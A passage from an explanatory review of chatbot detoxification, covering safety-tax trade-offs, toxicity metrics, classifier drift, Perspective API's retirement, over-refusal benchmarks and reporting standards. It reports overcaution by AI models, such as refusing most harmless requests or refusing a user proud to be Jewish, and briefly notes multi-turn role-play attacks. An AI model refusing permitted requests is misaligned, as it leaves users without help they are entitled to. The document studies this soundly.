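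The evidence suggests that training causes most of the loss of general ability. Training on the same reasoned refusals lowered one model's score by eight points and another's by one. Sun and colleagues kept average scores almost level by mixing in other tasks. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a favourable balance between safety and ability when a model writes its own safety examples, which fits Huang and colleagues' suggestion about familiar data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other remedies, including one that freezes the weights most important for reasoning. It also cites a study in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance, so Huang and colleagues' short refusals may have been so damaging for some reason other than their length. But small losses persist even with good methods, and tests of mathematics and programming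 can't rule out losses in other abilities.

Over-refusal is harder to remove. Sun and colleagues measured it in models with 7 billion parameters, along with the share of harmful requests, in the wide sense, that the models handled safely. SafeChain, STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 are earlier models that learned by imitating reasoned safety responses:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely |
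|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1% |
| Sun and colleagues, without borderline harmless prompts | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, with borderline harmless prompts | 22.3% | 96.1% |

The version that kept its mathematical ability in the earlier table has the same safety scores as the version that refused 47.7% of harmless requests, so the two appear to be the same model. If so, protecting general ability did not prevent over-refusal.

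With better training, a chatbot can become safer without becoming less helpful. The version trained with borderline harmless prompts beats STAR-1 on both measures. OpenAI's controlled test also improved helpfulness without a general loss of safety, and Mu and colleagues' chatbot stopped refusing every safe request once they added examples of bad refusals.

A badly trained chatbot can improve on both measures before it reaches any limit, so these results don't show that the trade-off can disappear. When Sun and colleagues added the borderline prompts, refusals of harmless requests fell by 25 percentage points, but safety fell by three. The model still refused nearly five times as many harmless requests as it had before safety training. A different mix of prompts might do better, but no model in the table combines high safety with the original refusal rate.

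Some conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness probably remains however good the training is, because people with different intentions can make the same request. A novelist and a harasser might both ask for a threatening message to a former partner. A chatbot that sees only the request can't fully help the novelist without also helping the harasser. A partial answer makes a wrong guess less serious, but the novelist may still get a weaker scene.

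The conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness should be milder for toxic language than for dangerous help, because a chatbot can usually convey the useful part of a reply without the abuse. Consistent with this, Yuan and colleagues found in their controlled test that the safety gain on malicious prompts was especially large for hate speech, and that the safe replies were also more helpful.

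## Measuring whether the chatbot became less toxic

A developer who has given up some helpfulness to reduce toxicity needs to know how much less toxic the chatbot has become. Developers usually test this by giving the same prompts to the chatbot before and after training, generating many replies from each version, and comparing the toxicity scores a classifier gives them. The measured reduction depends on the prompts, the number of replies and the classifier.

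### Two measures from 25 continuations

Many published figures come from RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues' test in which a model continues each half-sentence 25 times. If t(yᵢⱼ) is Perspective's score for continuation j of prompt i, and there are N prompts, the two standard measures are

expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ t(yᵢⱼ)

probability of toxicity = the share of prompts for which maxⱼ t(yᵢⱼ) ≥ 0.5.

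The first is the "average maximum toxicity" in the GPT-2 results above. Here are both for two prompts, with invented scores:

| Prompt | 24 lower scores | Highest score | At least one toxic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The new neighbours turned out to be" | 0.02 to 0.31 | 0.62 | Yes |
| "The referee walked over and" | 0.03 to 0.40 | 0.44 | No |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.44) / 2 = 0.53, and the probability of toxicity is 50%, yet only one continuation in 50 is toxic. If 20 of the first prompt's continuations, rather than one, had scored 0.62, neither measure would change. Some researchers therefore also report the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that count as toxic, which would rise from 2% to 40%.

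Both standard measures also increase with the number of continuations. If each continuation has a 3% chance of being toxic, the probability of toxicity is 14% with five continuations, 26% with ten and 53% with 25. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2, writing with no prompt, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.44 over 25 texts and 0.65 over 100. Results are therefore comparable only between tests that generate the same number of texts.

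The test suits base models better than chatbots, because users rarely send a chatbot half a sentence to complete. It also samples only 20 tokens. Welbl and colleagues point out that this can be too little context to judge, and that cutting off a longer word can leave "ass" at the end and set off the classifier. A developer testing a chatbot needs complete replies to messages that users might send.

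### Why the training classifier can't be the test

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 toxic replies to 1,000 provocations, and a classifier detects 80 of them. Training against that classifier cuts the detected replies to 8 and leaves the 20 it misses. The measured fall is 90%, but the true fall is 72%, from 100 to 28. If the chatbot has also learned to use sarcasm that the classifier misses, so that 60 toxic replies now go undetected, the measured fall is still 90% but the true fall is 32%, from 100 to 68.

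The PPO and Quark results on GPT-2 had this weakness, since Perspective supplied both the reward and the test scores. A second scorer helps, as it does during training, but only if its errors differ. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) compares scores for tweets and finds a correlation of 0.85 between Perspective and Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's own public data. The correlation between Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service was 0.72. OpenAI's service may be the more independent check, but its correlation is probably lower partly because the comparison used its highest score in any category, including categories other than toxic language.

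### What human raters saw in 2021

Welbl and colleagues ran the classic test of how far automatic scores can be trusted. They trained a base model with 1.4 billion parameters on web text and reduced its toxicity in three ways, none of them reinforcement learning:

- They removed documents from the training text that Perspective scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.
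- They had the model write up to four continuations, stopping at the first that a separate classifier rated below 0.01, or otherwise keeping the lowest-scoring one.
- They steered the model's word choice with PPLM.

The automatic measures fell dramatically:

| Version | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Probability of toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Probability of toxicity, toxic prompts |
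|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 44% | 87% |
| Strictest training filter | 0.33 | 17% | 41% |
| Output filter | 0.25 | 5% | 31% |
| Both filters | 0.20 | 1% | 8% |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.18 | 1% | 8% |

The researchers then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations from every version they tested. They included extra continuations with high scores, which would otherwise have been too rare to study, and corrected the averages for this. The raters agreed about as well as in other toxicity studies (an alpha of about 0.48). Their ratings also confirmed that the methods worked, because versions with lower average Perspective scores generally had lower average human ratings.

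The human ratings differed from Perspective's scores on the continuations that still scored badly. Among those that Perspective scored above 0.75, its average score stayed at about 0.85 for every version, while the average human rating dropped towards zero as detoxification became stronger. Most of the continuations that Perspective still scored as toxic were harmless, as in the example of one million replies. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Further training to remove the last high scores would mostly have taught the model to avoid such words.

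The strictest training filter also made the model worse at predicting text. Its loss, the logarithm of perplexity, rose to about that of an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Its accuracy on a test of predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Raters still found its continuations about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent as before, so the damage would not have been found by checking writing quality alone.

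Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering raised its loss more on the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, the loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. The loss also rose more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English.

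Even these comparisons can miss bias. Welbl and colleagues prove that an output filter that accepts at least a fraction ε of the model's text can raise the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n, where n is the length of the text in tokens. If the filter accepts a quarter of 100-token texts, the limit is about 0.014. A filter that rejected every sentence about women could therefore leave the loss almost unchanged. A small gap in loss doesn't rule out bias, although a large gap is evidence of it.

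Automatic scores can also show a bias that human ratings don't. With tweets as prompts, the filtered model's probability of toxicity was 22% after African American English and 14% after white-aligned English. Human raters found similar levels of toxicity after both, though with only 100 continuations per group they could have missed a small difference.

### What depending on Perspective cost

Perspective's scores changed over the years, often without announcement. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and found that the number of prompts rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, although their text was unchanged. The number of full sentences in the most toxic quarter of the scale had fallen from 25,000 to about 5,000.

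Rescoring the text behind HELM, a public benchmark that then compared 37 language models, changed the rank of 24 models on the toxic fraction, even though HELM was only about six months old. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd. Rescoring unchanged text from a detoxification method published a few months earlier lowered its expected maximum toxicity from 0.332 to 0.236.

Changes of this size can be mistaken for progress. Two conflicting figures for the original GPT-2 were given earlier, and a researcher who measured an unmodified copy at 0.385 but used 0.527 as the baseline would report a 27% reduction without having trained the model. Researchers can avoid this error by generating and scoring the baseline again.

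*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of the papers and to filter training text in 29. When they used it for both purposes, or also to supply labels, its mistakes became hard to find. For example, if the classifier filters out harmless text about gay people and is then used to grade the model, the score won't show that this text was removed.

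The survey also describes limits that many users didn't know about. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation didn't mention. If a chatbot gave three polite sentences of advice and then called the user an idiot, the insult might not affect the score. Jigsaw had also calibrated the scores on a collection of texts that was half toxic, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance of toxicity in ordinary traffic. Gehman and colleagues had treated the scores as calibrated probabilities.

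Nobody will be able to repeat these measurements after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw is offering no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, with identifiers in place of the texts. Researchers can use the archive as a fixed reference for comparing old results and checking new classifiers, but they can't use it to score what a new chatbot writes.

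Researchers now choose among several imperfect replacements:

| Tool | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Open, so anyone can keep a fixed copy | Shares Jigsaw's idea of toxicity; covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Free | Fixed categories, and OpenAI can change the model behind it |
| Guard models such as Llama Guard | Open, with a written policy | Results depend on a prompt that few researchers record carefully |
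| A general language model as judge | Can consider context | Shares that problem, and judges differ on borderline replies |

Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or else calibrated open classifiers reported beside them. They think no available classifier has both a stable version and a clear definition of what it measures.

### Two errors, reported together

A chatbot that refuses every request would have a toxicity score near zero, so a test has to measure over-refusal as well as harmful compliance (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply).

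Two public tests focus on over-refusal, and both cover harm in the wide sense. *XSTest* (2023) pairs safe questions that sound alarming with similar unsafe ones. Its results suggested that models were reacting to particular words. Llama 2, for instance, refused to answer "how to blow up a balloon", calling it meaningless. *OR-Bench* (2024) describes an automated way to produce many safe prompts that sound alarming. It aims to cover borderline cases, such as a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for, as well as obviously safe ones.

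Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in 21 open models (their results list 22). They used XSTest, OR-Bench and two sets of text about social groups: ToxiGen, which contains hate speech as well as harmless statements, and BOLD, which is mostly harmless. That gave 7.1 million replies. Two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, each judged whether a reply was a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. These are some of the results on OR-Bench, according to the Llama judge:

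| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

DeepSeek's model would rank first if the models were compared only on over-refusal, and Falcon would if they were compared only on harmful compliance. Airavata, an Indian model, refused two fifths of the harmless prompts but still complied with more than a tenth of the harmful ones.

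Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation between the two errors (−0.03) and conclude that they are largely independent. That conclusion depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Without it, the correlation in their published figures is about −0.4, which may indicate a trade-off, though 21 models are too few to be sure. Even a true correlation of zero across different models wouldn't contradict the earlier evidence that training one chatbot to be safer often makes it refuse more.

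Results for toxic language differed greatly from those for wider harm. DeepSeek-R1-7B complied with 29.7% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench but only 0.2% of those in ToxiGen. Over-refusal was often worse when prompts mentioned social groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in ToxiGen and 16.3% of those about Jewish people. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who said they were proud to be Jewish. Harmful compliance was mainly a problem on prompts about disability. Airavata complied with 9.0% of harmful prompts about mental disability, its highest rate for any group.

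The two judges agreed closely on over-refusal, with a correlation of 0.99, but loosely on harmful compliance, at 0.36. For Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, one put harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. They differed mostly over replies that contained disclaimers or gave indirect help. One of the researchers checked 50 replies on which the judges reportedly disagreed, and sided with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. The two figures can't both be right if the judges disagreed in all 50, so this check is weak evidence for which judge to believe.

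### What the companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI report on both unsafe responses and unnecessary refusals in their models' system cards. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused unnecessarily less often. On Anthropic's harmlessness tests, the company says, Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, and its over-refusal rate was among the lowest of any recent model. Anthropic reported mixed results for Claude Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5. These results concern harm in the broad sense, so they don't show whether any of the models became less insulting.

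Both companies have since released newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, six days after *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed Anthropic's latest card.

Percentages from the two companies' cards can't be compared. OpenAI chose challenging test requests from real use and red-teaming, so a high failure rate could reflect hard prompts more than a bad model. Each company also applies its own policy on what counts as harmful, and the audit shows that changing the judge alone can multiply a rate by ten. Tests of the model alone would not count requests blocked by filters outside it. Anthropic says the classifiers around Claude Fable 5.1 that guard against cyberattacks still block some harmless requests, which users experience as refusals.

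Results on public tests are only slightly easier to compare. Lee and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.0% of XSTest's safe questions before they trained it. Al Hasan and Biswas report 3.8% for a model of the same name.

### Other languages and long conversations

*PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) extends the RealToxicityPrompts measures to other languages, with ten continuations per prompt of up to 512 tokens each. Its scores come from Perspective, which makes comparisons between languages risky. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective rated German as more toxic, so a chatbot could appear more toxic in German only because of the scorer. In an example that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

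Comparing versions of the chatbot within one language avoids part of this problem, but it doesn't help with the Hindi insult. If the classifier scores the insult at 0.10 before training, its scores can't show whether the chatbot later uses the insult less or more. Before trusting a classifier in any language, a developer needs speakers of that language to label a test set. The 2026 audit included models built for Korean, Japanese and Arabic, among other languages, but tested them all in English, so it doesn't show how they behave towards most of their intended users.

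A chatbot is more likely to produce a toxic reply at some point in a long conversation than in a short one. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being toxic, a conversation with 50 replies has a 4.9% chance of containing at least one toxic reply. The real risk could be higher, because a user may be abusive for twenty turns, or gradually lead the chatbot into a role-play that it would have refused at the start. Tests therefore need to use whole conversations and measure both the share of replies that are toxic and the share of conversations that contain a toxic reply.

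Both companies now test conversations separately from single requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on attacks spread over several turns, and OpenAI says the model has also improved in severe cases where the danger comes from the wider context instead of one explicit request. This is encouraging for preventing dangerous help, but it doesn't show whether the model stays civil with an abusive user.

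### What a credible report contains

A claim that training made a chatbot less toxic should come with enough detail for someone else to check it:

- A definition of toxicity, with results for toxic language kept apart from results for dangerous help.
- A test scorer that played no part in training, with its version, the date, the threshold and any prompt it received.
- Scores for the original chatbot from the same scorer, prompts and sampling settings. Pozzobon and colleagues also ask researchers to publish the text their models wrote, so that others can score it again.
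- Ratings by people who don't know which version wrote each reply. They should see a random sample as well as the replies with high scores, and the report should say how often they agreed.
- Harmful compliance and over-refusal for the same version of the chatbot, along with a test of general ability.
- Separate results for the groups, dialects and languages that the chatbot's users are likely to bring up or write in, and for long conversations.
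- Results from more than one training run, because two runs with the same settings can differ widely.
- The number of replies tested. A developer who finds no toxic replies among 300 can't rule out a true rate of 1%, and reliably detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 replies from each version.
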